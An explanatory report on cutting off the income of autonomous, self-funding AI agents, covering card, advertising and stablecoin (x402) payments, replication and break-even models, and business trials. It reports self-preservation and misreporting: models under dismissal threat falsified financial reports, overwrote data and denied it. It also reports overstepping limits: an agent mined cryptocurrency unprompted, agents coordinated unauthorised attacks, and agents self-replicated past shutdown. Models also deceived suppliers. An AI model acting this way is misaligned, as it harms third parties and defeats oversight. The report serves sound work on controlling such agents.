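# Demonetisation as a lever against autonomous AI agents that earn money

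## How AI agents earn and spend money, and who could stop the flow

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools, websites and accounts. Some agents can now take payment, hold funds and buy the computing they run on. The operator is the person or organisation that starts an agent and supplies its accounts or starting funds. An agent is self-funding if its income covers its running costs. Demonetisation means cutting off, withholding or reclaiming the income of an account, site or agent. Banks, advertising companies and governments have long used it against spammers, click fraudsters and sanctioned firms. It may also stop an AI agent that has to pay for its own computing, even if nobody can find the agent's operator or the machine it runs on.

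"Harmful" here covers fraud, spam, breaking into other people's computers, and continuing to run after someone entitled to stop the agent has tried to. An agent that does honest work is therefore harmful if it copies itself to a newly rented server after its operator has ordered it to shut down. A bank that checks only a harmful agent's income may find nothing wrong. For example, *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (Marino and Juels, 2025) describes a hypothetical agent that raises money through ordinary cryptocurrency trading and spends it on computing for cyberattacks.

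### One agent's cycle

Suppose a freelance developer sets up an agent that reads public procurement notices and writes short summaries for small building firms. The agent sells a monthly subscription for $20, payable by card. It publishes some summaries on a free website with advertisements. It also sells single lookups to other people's software for one cent each, paid in a digital token.

*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent's running costs into model use, outside tools, server rental and storage, transaction fees, and failed attempts. An agent whose expected income at least covers these costs can keep running without a sponsor. It can pay through its operator's accounts, with a bank card on file, or with its own cryptocurrency, which some resellers of model access and some cloud firms accept.

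An agent that earns its own money still depends on its suppliers. Qu and colleagues point out that a self-funding agent on a single server stops when the hosting company switches that server off, however much money the agent has. The model provider and the host are therefore among the firms that could interrupt the cycle on the spending side.

On the earning side, much depends on whose name is on the account. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) explains that software cannot become a customer of a conventional financial firm on its own. Someone has to open the account and pass know-your-customer (KYC) checks, which establish the customer's identity. A blockchain wallet has no such requirement. In the example, the card and advertising accounts are in the developer's name, while the wallet is in no one's name.

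### The card sale

When a building firm buys a subscription from the agent, the agent's checkout page passes the card details to a payment processor, such as PayPal or Square, which handles card sales for merchants. The Congressional Research Service's *Credit Card Swipe Fees and Routing Restrictions* (2024) describes what happens next. The request goes to the acquiring bank, which accepts card payments on the merchant's behalf, then over a card network such as Visa or Mastercard to the issuing bank, which gave the customer the card. The issuing bank checks for sufficient funds and signs of fraud, and approves or declines the payment. This is called authorisation, and no money has yet moved between the banks. The banks then reconcile the details and the issuing bank sends the funds. These steps, called clearing and settlement, usually take another one to three business days. The chain is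 shorter for American Express and Discover, where one company acts as the network and as both banks.

The acquiring bank generally credits the merchant before the issuing bank has paid, in effect making a short loan. If the acquiring bank fears many chargebacks (reversals after customers dispute a charge), it will typically keep part of the merchant's money in a reserve account until the dispute period has passed. Acquiring banks use these payout holds to protect themselves, for reasons unrelated to AI.

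Only financial institutions can join Visa or Mastercard, so an acquiring bank has to sponsor every merchant that takes their cards, according to *Merchant Processing* (2014). This is a handbook for examiners at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States. The bank is also responsible for merchants that sign up through a processor. Hundreds of outside companies recruit and serve merchants, but relatively few large and midsize banks dominate the acquiring business. The handbook is twelve years old and covers one country. If the pattern still holds, acquiring banks are a plausible chokepoint, meaning a stage served by so few intermediaries that their refusal is hard to get round.

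Card fees limit what an agent can sell this way. According to the Congressional Research Service, PayPal charged 49 cents plus 2.99 per cent of each sale in 2024. That fee is about $1.09 on the $20 subscription, but on a one-cent lookup it would be about 49 times the price.

### The advertising payout

The free website earns its money from advertisers, who each set a budget and a maximum bid. When a reader opens one of the agent's pages, an advertising exchange auctions the ad space on it in a fraction of a second. The ad network, the company that signed the website up, shows the winning advertisement and counts views and clicks. It deducts its share and credits the rest to the publisher, the account holder, who in this case is the developer. One company may run both the exchange and the network.

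Ad networks commonly pay once a month, after the balance has passed a minimum, into a bank account or a similar service. Weeks can therefore pass between a click and the payment for it, which gives the network time to inspect the traffic and cancel the credit. Music and video royalties work similarly, with a platform or distributor counting the plays and paying the uploader later.

There is little evidence that agents earn money like this. Qu and colleagues cite a LinkedIn post whose author reported that an agent had published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week through a platform's payment scheme. They do not give the agent's costs or say how much of the money came from advertising.

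### The stablecoin payment and x402

The agent takes payment for the one-cent lookups in a stablecoin, a blockchain token meant to hold the value of a currency, usually the US dollar. The coins go to a self-custodied wallet, a blockchain account controlled by whoever holds its secret key, with no firm keeping the funds. Much of the appeal of stablecoins is that they suit small payments. The blockchain security company OpenZeppelin (2026), citing figures from the trading firm Keyrock, reports that 76 per cent of agents' blockchain payments are below 30 cents, which is roughly the fixed fee on a card sale.

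The lookups use x402, an open standard that lets software pay for a web resource as part of the request. The name comes from "402 Payment Required", a web status code that had long gone unused. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase started the standard and later gave it to the Linux Foundation. In July, the Linux Foundation (2026) announced that the x402 Foundation was operating with 40 members, including Visa, Mastercard and Stripe. PayPal joined in November, according to EconoTimes' *PayPal Gains a Governing Board Seat at x402 Foundation* (2026).

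Coinbase's *x402*, an introduction for developers, and the more formal *x402 Specification v2* describe the sequence:

1. The buyer's software asks the seller's server for a resource, here a summary.
2. The server answers with code 402 and a price list that software can read. It gives the amount, the token, the blockchain, the receiving address and a time limit. An example in the specification asks for 10,000 units of USDC, a dollar stablecoin that divides into millionths. That is one cent, with a limit of 60 seconds.
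3. The buyer's software repeats the request and attaches a signed authorisation. This names the paying and receiving addresses, the amount, a start time and an expiry time, and it carries a random number that works only once, so that nobody can cash the same authorisation twice.
4. The server checks the authorisation itself or sends it to a facilitator, a service that checks x402 payments and submits them to the blockchain. The facilitator confirms that the signature is valid, the balance sufficient, the amount high enough and the time window open. It also compares the details with the price list and simulates the transfer to see that it would succeed.
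5. The server prepares the summary. Then it, or the facilitator, submits the transfer to the blockchain, and the facilitator waits for confirmation.
6. The server delivers the summary with a receipt.

The facilitator does not check who the buyer or seller is. The agent that sold the summary can use the same method a moment later to buy a model call.

A facilitator is in a much weaker position to block payments than an acquiring bank. Cloudflare's *x402* documentation describes the facilitator as optional and notes that it never holds the funds. Coinbase's design rules forbid any payment scheme that would let a facilitator move money except as the client intends. According to the launch notice for x402's second version, anyone can add a new facilitator or blockchain. A facilitator can refuse an address, but the seller can then use another facilitator or submit the transfer itself.

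The company that issues the coin is harder to avoid. *Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026), an analysis for the blockchain-tracing firm TRM Labs, found that 99.6 per cent of the value settled through known x402 facilitators on three blockchains was in USDC. One company, Circle, issues USDC and can freeze coins at a given address. Marino and Juels identify two other points where payments could be stopped: exchanges, where holders swap coins for ordinary money, and custodial wallets, where a firm keeps the keys. An agent that buys its computing directly with stablecoins may need neither, and a bank cannot reverse the transfer afterwards, as it often can with a mistaken or fraudulent bank payment.

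This could change if x402 spreads beyond blockchains. The Linux Foundation intends the standard to carry card payments as well as stablecoins, and an x402 payment made by card would again involve the acquiring bank and the issuing bank.

### Three levers

| Lever | When it acts | What its user must know | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment controls | Before or during a payment | That a particular account, merchant or address belongs to a harmful agent | Banks, card networks, processors, exchanges, custodial wallets, stablecoin issuers |
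| Exclusion from payouts | After the earning, before the release | That the traffic, content or account breaks the payer's rules | Ad networks, royalty platforms, online marketplaces |
| Revenue audits | Afterwards | Who received the income, what they declared, and what independent records show | Tax authorities, platforms, courts |

Payment controls leave the least time for judgement. An issuing bank can at least see a merchant with a sponsor behind it. On x402, as Hodge observes, the agent signs the payment and a facilitator broadcasts it without human review, so there is no point at which to add a confirmation step or review queue. The payments are also too small to set off most alarms based on value, and so numerous that they set off nearly every alarm based on count. The blockchain record doesn't show whether an agent or a simple scheduled script made the payment. A control at this stage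 therefore has to rely on a list of suspect accounts and addresses drawn up beforehand.

Exclusion from payouts requires less knowledge. An ad network can withhold money for fake clicks without learning whether a person or an agent produced them. But this is possible only if someone holds the money after it is earned and before it is paid out. The ad network holds the agent's advertising income, while the coins for the one-cent lookups go straight from the buyer's wallet to the agent's, with nobody holding them in between.

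A revenue audit checks declared income against independent records of income and spending. If the developer declares $300 a month while the agent spends $2,000 a month on servers, an auditor has reason to ask where the rest came from. Public blockchains help auditors add up the amounts because they show every transfer, but they link transfers to addresses, not names. Registries let people declare that they own an agent's address, but Hodge reports that declaring is voluntary and that most participants don't do it. The money may also be gone by the time of the audit, and recovering it requires a person to bill or an asset to seize.

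### Four cases

How much a cut-off matters depends on who wants the agent to run, and why.

The developer in the example wants a profit, which is the most common reason for running an agent that earns money. If the income stops, the developer no longer has a reason to run the agent, but may open a new account or try another line of business.

A sponsor who doesn't seek profit pays for the agent's models and servers out of other funds. The agent might be an experiment, a political project or a tool for sabotage. Qu and colleagues consider such an agent easy for its sponsor to stop, since the sponsor need only end the process or revoke the agent's credentials. Outsiders achieve little by blocking the agent's earnings, because it doesn't depend on that income. They would have to block the sponsor's payments to model providers and hosts.

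In the third case, a self-funding agent keeps running after its operator has left. In *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, Hu and Fangting (2026) imagine agents that go on trading after their operators die or lose their keys, or after the collectives that ran them dissolve. In their scenario, an agent with an empty wallet stalls, and anyone can revive it by topping up the wallet, even decades later. The paper is speculative design built around a fictional technical standard dated 2035, but it points to a real forerunner, Spore.fun, a project launched in 2024 in which agents hold their own wallets and issue tokens to pay for their computing. Qu and colleagues acknowledge that no fully self-sustaining agent exists yet, and that most such projects depend on a single source of income, typically joke cryptocurrencies. They also expect early developers to share a wallet with their agents, because the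 developers want some of the proceeds. A developer can cut off an agent's money by emptying a shared wallet, so the purest form of the third case, in which the agent alone controls its money, will probably be slower to appear.

Finally, an agent may act against its operator's wishes. Marino and Juels relay a report from researchers at the Chinese technology company Alibaba, who found that an agent under development had opened hidden network connections and begun mining cryptocurrency without being instructed to. Mining pays newly issued coins to a wallet, so no customer's bank or ad network was involved that could have blocked the payment. But the agent depended on its operator's machines, and an operator in this position has good reason to help stop the flow. It can switch off the hardware, revoke credentials and report the wallet address to exchanges.

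Qu and colleagues warn that software rewarded for steady income may drift from lawful work into spam or phishing if those pay better. Their examples are of people using language models for such schemes, so it remains a conjecture that an agent would drift into them unprompted. If the developer in the example died and the agent began sending phishing messages to pay for its server, the building firms' $20 subscriptions would still arrive each month and would look the same to their banks.

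## Theory: when losing income would stop an agent

Cutting off an agent's income stops it only if it needs that income to keep running and cannot replace it before its savings run out. Qu and colleagues model the need by placing agents on four levels of independence:

- **Level 1.** The agent can use tools and carry out long tasks, but a sponsor supplies its accounts, computing and money.
- **Level 2.** The agent controls its own funds, buys its own services and earns enough to pay for them. It still depends on one host or one identity-checked account.
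- **Level 3.** The agent can rent new servers, transfer its keys, instructions and memory to them, and resume work there. Closing one server removes only one copy.
- **Level 4.** The agent can also change its strategies, tools and code, test the changes and undo those that fail. It can therefore adapt when platforms change their rules.

An agent reaches Level 2 when it meets a break-even condition:

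E[R] ≥ C_op = C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

R is the agent's revenue over a chosen period, such as a day or a week, and E[R] is the average revenue it can expect. C_op is the agent's total running cost over the same period, made up of model use (C_inf), outside tools (C_tool), servers and storage (C_cloud), transaction fees (C_tx) and failed attempts (C_retry).

The period over which an agent's income is compared with its costs matters. Qu and colleagues point out that an agent need not make a profit all the time. It can earn in one narrow line of work, or only now and then, and use the surplus to pay its bills at other times.

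Conway Research's open-source template for self-funding agents makes the condition a rule in the software. The template's creator, who goes by Sigil, defines such an agent partly by the line "If it cannot pay, it stops existing." According to the cryptocurrency publication Bankless, the agent regularly checks its wallet balance, cuts its spending when the balance is low and shuts down when the balance reaches zero.

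### Closures, holds and savings

The break-even condition has no term for enforcement. The following example adds one, with invented figures.

Suppose an agent earns $100 a day through an online platform and spends $60, including $45 on model use, leaving $40 a day. The platform then starts closing its account every ten days on average. Each time, the agent pays $150 for a new account and loses $500, the last five days' revenue, which the platform had not yet paid out. Each closure therefore costs $650, or $65 a day averaged over ten days. The agent's net income falls from +$40 to −$25 a day, so savings of $1,000 would last 40 days.

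In general, net income per day is R − C − (K + hR)/T. Here R is daily revenue, C is daily running cost, K is the price of a new account, h is the length of the hold in days, and T is the average number of days between closures. The table changes one part of the example at a time, except in its last row.

| Situation | Net income per day | How long $1,000 lasts |
|---|---|---|
| No closures | +$40 | Indefinitely |
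| Closures every ten days, five-day hold | −$25 | 40 days |
| Same closures, no hold | +$25 | Indefinitely |
| Same closures and hold, but half the revenue arrives in stablecoins | $0 | Indefinitely |
| Same closures and hold, but model use costs half as much | −$2.50 | 400 days |
| Model use costs half as much, and revenue falls by the same $22.50 | −$13.75 | 73 days |

Most of the damage comes from the hold. With it, the platform can make the agent unprofitable by closing an account every 16 days instead of about every four. But a hold works only on money that passes through an intermediary. If half the revenue goes straight to the agent's own wallet in stablecoins, each closure costs $400 instead of $650, and the agent breaks even.

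Cheaper models weaken the lever considerably. When the cost of model use halves, the daily loss falls from $25 to $2.50. To restore the old loss, the platform would have to hold payments for a little over seven days instead of five, which would also delay payments to honest sellers.

Competition could undo some of this effect. Other agents would also pay less for their models, and some would cut their prices. The online essay *What happens when AI agents become self-sustaining and begin to replicate?* describes a hypothetical agent that uses fewer model calls than its rivals, underbids them and spends the surplus on copies of itself. Another agent in the essay attempts jobs beyond its ability and runs out of money. In the last row of the table, customers receive the whole saving as lower prices, and the agent loses $13.75 a day.

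Averages also leave out the timing of payments. A new account costs $150 and pays out nothing for its first five days, during which the agent spends another $300 on running costs. If closures come exactly every ten days and the agent starts with $1,000 and no account, it runs out of money on day 32, shortly after buying its fourth account. By then it has lost less than $1,000 if revenue still in the hold is counted, but it cannot spend that revenue.

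The example favours the platform by assuming that every account survives for at least five days. If the platform closes an account on its second day, the agent can lose only two days' revenue. The example also assumes that closures never become rarer. An operator who learned which behaviour triggers them might keep each account open longer, and the agent would be profitable again if accounts lasted more than 16 days.

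### Copies, and whether control can eliminate them

Level 3 has a condition of its own, which Qu and colleagues call a race:

λ_spawn > λ_takedown

The left side is the rate at which new copies start working, and the right side is the rate at which hosts and others remove copies. As long as the left side is larger, the family of copies survives even though individual copies disappear.

This race depends on the break-even condition because each copy needs a server and some starting funds. Suppose a copy costs $400 to set up. A copy with a surplus of $40 a day can then pay for another every ten days. If hosts shut down each copy after 20 days on average, the family grows. If account closures leave every copy losing $25 a day, the family can pay for new copies only from savings, and it shrinks once those are spent.

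Dogariu and Pouwelse (2026), in *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money*, simulated a fleet of this kind. Each program runs on a rented server, shares openly licensed videos and holds a Bitcoin wallet. Every 12 hours it follows fixed rules. If it has less than 30 days of server time left, it buys more. If it can afford a copy and still keep enough money for about 90 more days, it rents a server for the copy and gives the copy 40 per cent of the remaining Bitcoin. If it has less than two days left, it sends its money to the richest program still running and lets its lease expire.

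With €10,000 and no income, the fleet grew to 33 servers and ran out of money on day 153. With a simulated income, it kept between 40 and 80 servers running over 510 days, during which 268 programs started and 190 stopped. The simulation shows that the same software spreads or disappears depending on whether income exceeds rent. It doesn't show that such a fleet would find customers, because nobody paid for the service.

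The rules also suggest that cutting off income would be a slow way to stop a program. A program that has just copied itself can run for about three months without earning anything. Dogariu and Pouwelse expected programs with larger reserves to survive pauses in income better, but that advantage did not appear.

A host could do more damage by closing a server without warning than by letting its lease run out. Only that server holds the key to its wallet, so the fleet would lose the Bitcoin in it. When a lease runs out, the program has time to transfer the money first.

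Qu and colleagues conclude that centralised control by cloud providers, platforms or governments "affects prevalence, not existence". They reason that an agent can spread copies of itself across companies and countries, and that a cryptocurrency wallet makes it less dependent on any one sponsor.

This conclusion is too strong for a particular family of copies. By their own condition, no copies will be left if removals outpace new ones for long enough. Dogariu and Pouwelse's fleet, for example, rents all its servers through one marketplace, SporeStack, and every program installs updates from one code repository. Whoever controls the marketplace or the repository could stop the fleet without cutting off its income.

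The conclusion is more plausible for such agents in general, because anyone with the software and a little money can start another one. But Qu and colleagues accept that the difficulty of earning enough helps explain why no fully self-sovereign agent exists today. Economic conditions have so far affected whether these agents exist, as well as how common they are.

Whether reducing the number of agents is enough depends on the harm. Removing nine in ten spamming agents of equal size would remove most of their spam. But if a single agent could do grave damage, those that remained would still be dangerous. Qu and colleagues cite early malware and botnets as rare systems that had lasting effects. Hu and Fangting expect control of ownerless agents to resemble quarantine, with websites delisting the agents, stablecoin issuers freezing their coins and data services refusing to supply them.

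### Agents that do not need the income

A sponsor can offset account closures quite cheaply. In the example above, the sponsor could keep the agent running by paying $25 a day, or about $9,100 a year. If the agent lost all its revenue, the sponsor would have to pay the full $60 a day, or $21,900 a year. That might discourage a hobbyist, but it would be a minor expense for a company or a government.

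An agent can also do harm before it needs any income. With $1,000 and no revenue, the example agent could run for 16 days. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) describes an incident in which agents at OpenAI set up a message board on the company's internal infrastructure, shared vulnerabilities they had found, and coordinated unauthorised attacks on outside systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. These agents ran inside their developer's infrastructure and did not need income, so banks and advertising networks had no payments to block.

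Some agents might obtain computing without paying for it. Crawley and Tanaka list stealing the access keys that customers use to buy model calls, breaking into other people's machines to run a freely downloadable model, and copying a model's own weights to an outside server. Criminals already hijack computers to mine cryptocurrency, and the Alibaba agent that began mining without being told to also used machines someone else was paying for.

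In Crawley and Tanaka's model of such a population, every agent tries to add more agents in each round. A fraction q of these attempts succeed, each success adds κ agents on average, and a fraction μ of the existing agents drop out. The population grows if q is greater than μ/κ. For example, if each success adds two agents and 10 per cent drop out in each round, the population grows when more than 5 per cent of attempts succeed. If enforcement doubles the losses to 20 per cent, the required success rate doubles to 10 per cent.

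This threshold does not depend on the number of agents if they work separately. Agents that work together may have a better chance of success in a larger group, because they can divide the work and share discoveries. Crawley and Tanaka show that there can then be a critical population size, below which a group shrinks and above which a group of equally capable agents grows. Ecologists call this the strong Allee effect, after 1930s work that found goldfish survived longer in groups than alone.

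In the model, income affects losses because agents drop out when they exhaust their computing budgets. Demonetisation could therefore keep a population that pays for its own computing below the critical size. It would do little against a population that runs on stolen computing, because the victim pays. Defenders would have to raise the losses in other ways, such as finding the intrusions and revoking the stolen keys.

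Crawley and Tanaka describe their work as a toy theory and do not offer it as a forecast. Its basic form favours growth by assuming that computing never becomes scarce and that a large population is no easier to detect than a small one.

### Displacement from lawful work to crime

Displacement is a move to another payment rail, platform or activity after one has been closed. It can make an agent more harmful. Suppose the example agent could also earn $70 a day from phishing, with the same running costs of $60 and no account closures. Lawful work makes $40 a day after costs and phishing only $10, so an agent or operator interested only in money would choose the lawful work. Once the lawful platform starts closing accounts, the lawful work makes a net loss of $25 a day, and phishing becomes more profitable by $35 a day.

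This reversal requires enforcement to be stricter on lawful work than on crime. That could easily happen, because a reputable platform knows its sellers and can close their accounts, while nobody oversees a phishing operation in the same way. The risk is greatest if platforms exclude agents merely for being agents. A platform that closed accounts for fraud but let honest agents keep theirs would make crime less attractive relative to lawful work.

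Whether an agent would make the switch by itself depends partly on its goal. Xu, who favours giving agents economic independence, writes in *The Agent Economy* (2026) that machines have no drive of their own to survive and that someone else must specify their goals. But an operator can specify survival as the goal. According to Bankless, Conway's template is designed to put survival ahead of completing tasks.

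There is some experimental evidence that this kind of pressure leads to misconduct. *Survive at All Costs* (2026) describes a test in which four language models each played a financial manager who reports a company's results to its board. The researchers told the models that they would be dismissed if the company had consecutive losses. All four reported correctly in the company's profitable years, 2020 and 2021. When the company lost money, models sometimes falsified the report, and they often overwrote the raw data as well. Three of the four models denied making the changes when asked, even when shown the evidence.

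*When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026) reports a broader test of how often eight models broke their constraints in economic tasks. The rates ranged from 8.5 per cent for GLM-5 to 40.6 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small and fairly old model. GPT-5.4's rate was 10.7 per cent.

Neither test checked whether an agent would turn to crime after losing a lawful source of income. The dismissal test comes closer, but it concerned false reporting in a role the model already had. Finding victims and running a fraud for weeks would take more ability and more persistent misconduct. Qu and colleagues expect that training models to respect legal and ethical limits will make turning to crime less likely, but they do not expect it to rule this out.

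### Blocking income or blocking purchases of computing

People worried about agents that copy themselves before most of today's tools for agent payments existed. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey that draws on 2024 work by the evaluation organisation METR, treats autonomous replication as a special danger because it could put AI systems beyond human control. The survey estimated that replication would require the ability to complete software tasks that take weeks. It reported that GPT-5 could complete tasks of two hours and 17 minutes about half the time. Models have improved greatly since then.

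If such an agent appeared, defenders could try to block its income or its purchases. The case for concentrating on purchases is that an agent could defraud many kinds of victim in many countries, more than any authority can watch. But it has to spend the proceeds on computing, which it must buy from someone. As it grows, it needs more computing, and its purchases become easier to notice.

The reply is that computing is also hard to lock down. Suitable processors are spread around the world, in data centres and in ordinary gaming computers. Some sellers ask few questions, people or companies can buy on an agent's behalf, and a country with lax rules may attract the business that others turn away. Small, separate groups of agents would also be harder to find than one large operation. Even if that is right, controls could still deny rogue agents most of the world's processors and keep them far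 smaller than lawful AI companies.

Current markets partly support both positions. Xu acknowledges that an agent cannot persist without computing and that centralised cloud providers require human payment methods. He proposes a network in which owners of processors offer them for sale on a blockchain and agents bid from their own wallets. Parts of this already exist. According to *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (2026), Venice.ai sells access to open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, for cryptocurrency without requiring an account. SporeStack, the marketplace in Dogariu and Pouwelse's simulation, sells server time for Bitcoin.

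An agent cannot use these sellers to get round every refusal. The developer of a closed model can decide who may use it, directly or through approved resellers. An agent that lost access to such a model might have to use an open-weight one, and if its work suffered, its revenue would fall. In the example, model use accounts for three quarters of the running costs, so a refusal by the model supplier would matter most.

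*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) proposed that sellers of computing power check their customers. It had the large needs of frontier models in mind, so the checks might miss a single agent that rents one small server. An organisation can also limit its own agents in advance. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends caps on resources, the number of agents and cumulative spending, but places runaway replication at the edge of what the deploying organisation can address. A spending cap on the organisation's accounts would not limit an agent that had its own wallet and income.

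However, a wallet does not protect an agent from its host. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri et al., 2026) distinguishes an agent's ability to act on its own judgement from its ability to resist tampering and shutdown. A wallet provides neither ability. It lets the agent pay without waiting for human approval, which software can also do through conventional financial services, but an administrator can still switch off the server.

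Some developers try to remove this weakness with trusted execution environments, sealed areas of a processor whose contents even the machine's owner cannot read. Hu and Fangting explain that an agent can create its keys there, so that its operator cannot extract them or sign payments in its place. This would prevent the operator from emptying the wallet, but the machine's owner could still cut the power.

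Copies on other servers would protect an agent better. To stop a Level 3 agent, defenders would have to persuade each of its hosts to act before the agent bought more server space.

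## Trials and payment records: what agents earn and spend today

Evidence on whether real agents can meet the break-even condition comes from trials in which a company gave an agent a business to run, from agents already operating outside such trials, and from blockchains that record millions of small payments.

### Trials of agents running a business

Bottleneck Labs' *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business* describes a 24-hour trial in July 2026. The company put an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in charge of GutCheck, an iPhone app with 61 users, and told it to grow the business as much as possible. The agent had its own computer, an email account, $250 in a bank account and $100 on a virtual Visa card. Bottleneck Labs also paid for unlimited use of the model.

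After 24 hours the app had 66 users and no new revenue, and the balance had fallen from $350 to $250.50. The $99.50 difference matches the price of a campaign that the agent set up on a user-testing service. The campaign offered 50 testers an incentive to pay for the app, so the agent was in effect buying its own sales. Bottleneck Labs reported a $447 loss in its headline, which the balances alone do not explain.

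The $99.50 leaves out the cost of the model. The agent's prompts came to 320.7 million tokens, the units of text that suppliers charge for. At an illustrative price of $1 per million, they would have cost $321, nearly all the money the agent started with.

Bot detection kept the agent off Reddit and Product Hunt, and login errors kept it from buying advertisements from Apple and Meta. When a patient-support forum also blocked it, the agent emailed the forum's founder, who agreed to post about the app himself. It also sent many emails to people who had tested the app. Some obstacles were faults in the trial, such as a card service that failed to supply a security code, so a better-equipped agent might have sold something. Still, bot controls that websites adopted for other reasons already make it harder for an agent to earn money.

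Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) lasted longer and went better. Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs put a version of the Claude model in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. In the first phase the shop lost money, partly because employees talked the agent into selling goods below cost, and Anthropic concluded that it would not hire the agent for the job. In the second phase, newer models ran shops in San Francisco, New York and London, and loss-making weeks largely disappeared. The agent could now see what it had paid for its stock, and Anthropic made it check prices and delivery times before quoting them.

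The agent did not control the shop's spending. Anthropic gave it no way to pay suppliers, so that a person would check each purchase. People also delivered the goods and filled the shelves. Making a profit with that much human help falls short of self-funding.

Andon Labs has since put agents in charge of other real shops. Distill Intelligence, a site that tracks AI news, reports that an agent called Mona made 44,000 Swedish kronor in sales, before costs.

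Simulations make it easier to compare models. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for one simulated year. It orders stock, sets prices and negotiates with suppliers, and its score is the money it has at the end. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led in September 2026 with an average of $15,515. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives averages of $14,428 for GPT-6 Sol, $10,537 for Grok 4.7 and $9,235 for Claude Opus 5.5. According to the research group Epoch AI, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, four times the best model's average.

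GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 and Opus 5.5 all deceived their suppliers. Opus 5.5 invented price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 adopted a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. A bank that looked only at these businesses' income would see ordinary sales of snacks and drinks, because the fraud was in their purchasing.

Freelance work needs less capital than a shop. In 2025, the best agent on the Remote Labor Index, a test made up of freelance projects, completed only 2.5 per cent of them acceptably. Models have improved so much since then that this figure is out of date. In a newer test, which Hong (2026) describes in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, six models attempted tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. But customers also buy plenty of cheaper, rougher work, so an agent might earn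 enough without meeting that standard.

*RepliBench*, published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2025, tested money-making as one of the abilities an agent would need to copy itself across the internet. Models had some success in persuading simulated people to give them money, but every model failed a simulated know-your-customer (KYC) check. The institute concluded that models would struggle to use conventional finance without human help. It also expected later models to do much better on the check as image generation improved, so the failure is weak evidence about today's models.

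Security researchers have also tested agents on simulated copies of blockchains, where the agents found exploitable flaws in programs that hold other people's funds. Agents could use such flaws to steal money without needing a customer, an employer or an advertising network.

### Agents at large

The best-known agents outside trials have lived on gifts, speculation, subsidies or someone else's computers.

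Truth Terminal is a chatbot that the researcher Andy Ayrey set up to post on the social network X. In 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen sent it $50,000 in bitcoin. Later that year a stranger created a joke cryptocurrency called GOAT, the chatbot promoted it, and people sent coins to the chatbot's wallet. The wallet's holdings rose to more than $1 million on paper. Ayrey controlled the wallet, so he could have cut the chatbot off from its money. The income also depended on a speculative craze, which another agent could not count on repeating.

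Automaton, an agent template from Conway Research, gives the agent its own wallet, and the agent shuts down when its balance reaches zero. The person who installs it supplies the first funds, and the agent then signs its own payments. However, whoever administers the machine can also take the money unless the wallet's key is kept in sealed hardware. Qu and colleagues report that no such agent has yet fully sustained itself.

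iLands has tried something similar with thousands of agents. People set up agents on this platform, and the agents offer services to earn the computing they use. In September, Koebler (2026), in *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide*, reported that iLands agents were emailing journalists, lawyers and academics with unsolicited offers, such as checking an article's facts for $20. Jeff Sebo, who studies the possible consciousness of AI systems, received about 40 emails in a week, and most of them asked for money. Tedium's *The Worst Spam Emails* (2026) describes similar offers at about $25.

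The journalist Ernie Smith also received these emails. Smith (2026) reproduced a post by the platform's founder, Kaixin Tang, with unusually clear figures on the agents' costs. The platform had more than 27,000 agents. Each started with 3,000 to 10,000 "tokens" and spent an average of about 230 a day. On iLands, a token is a unit of account worth about a tenth of a cent of computing. An average agent therefore cost about 23 cents a day to run, and its starting balance would last 13 to 43 days without income.

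An agent that uses up its balance enters a recoverable state called Deep Rest. Only 173 agents, or 0.6 per cent, were in it when Tang wrote. The others were not necessarily earning enough to keep running, since recent arrivals would still have been spending their starting balances and Tang said the company was covering much of the cost.

An average agent costs 23 cents a day to run, so one $20 sale would keep it running for almost three months, and a great many emails could be worth sending to win a single customer. Sales seem to have been rare. *AI Has Learned to Panhandle* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes an agent called Yun that reported no orders in 26 days. Yun was asking for money at the time, so its report is weak evidence by itself, but Koebler also found that many of the emails were about how little the agents were making.

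iLands was in a far better position than any bank to stop these agents. It ran their infrastructure, set the price of their computing and subsidised them. Tang said that a review had found no platform instruction or human orchestration behind the emails to Sebo. The company added an unsubscribe link and began reviewing limits on how often agents could write to people. Blocking customers' payments would have done little to reduce the spam, because agents with no sales had no payments to block. It might even have made the spam worse, since the agents were writing to strangers because they were short of money.

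Alibaba's researchers discovered that an agent they were training was mining cryptocurrency without authorisation, after a firewall flagged suspicious traffic from the training servers. They described the mining as a cost to the company because it diverted processors from training. Alibaba controlled the machines, but any coins already mined would belong to whoever held the key to the receiving wallet.

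### Why counts of x402 payments differ

Blockchain records offer a far larger sample than these few cases. Anyone can count the payments that software makes through x402, but published totals differ widely. Bitquery's *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026) reports $2.59 billion for August 2026 alone. The card network Visa puts the adjusted total since x402's launch in May 2025 at $15.0 million.

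Other estimates fall between these. Grigera Naón (2026) reports in *AI agents are on a shopping spree* that the blockchain-analysis company Chainalysis counted more than 138 million payments on Base, a blockchain that Coinbase developed. FintecDaily's *1.38 亿笔链上支付之后，AI Agent 到底在买什么？* (2026) gives totals from the same research that also include Solana and other blockchains. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) covers Base over 280 days, and Hodge's work for TRM Labs covers Base, Solana and Polygon.

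| Source | What it covers | Payments | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visa | x402 since May 2025, adjusted | 109.6 million | $15.0 million |
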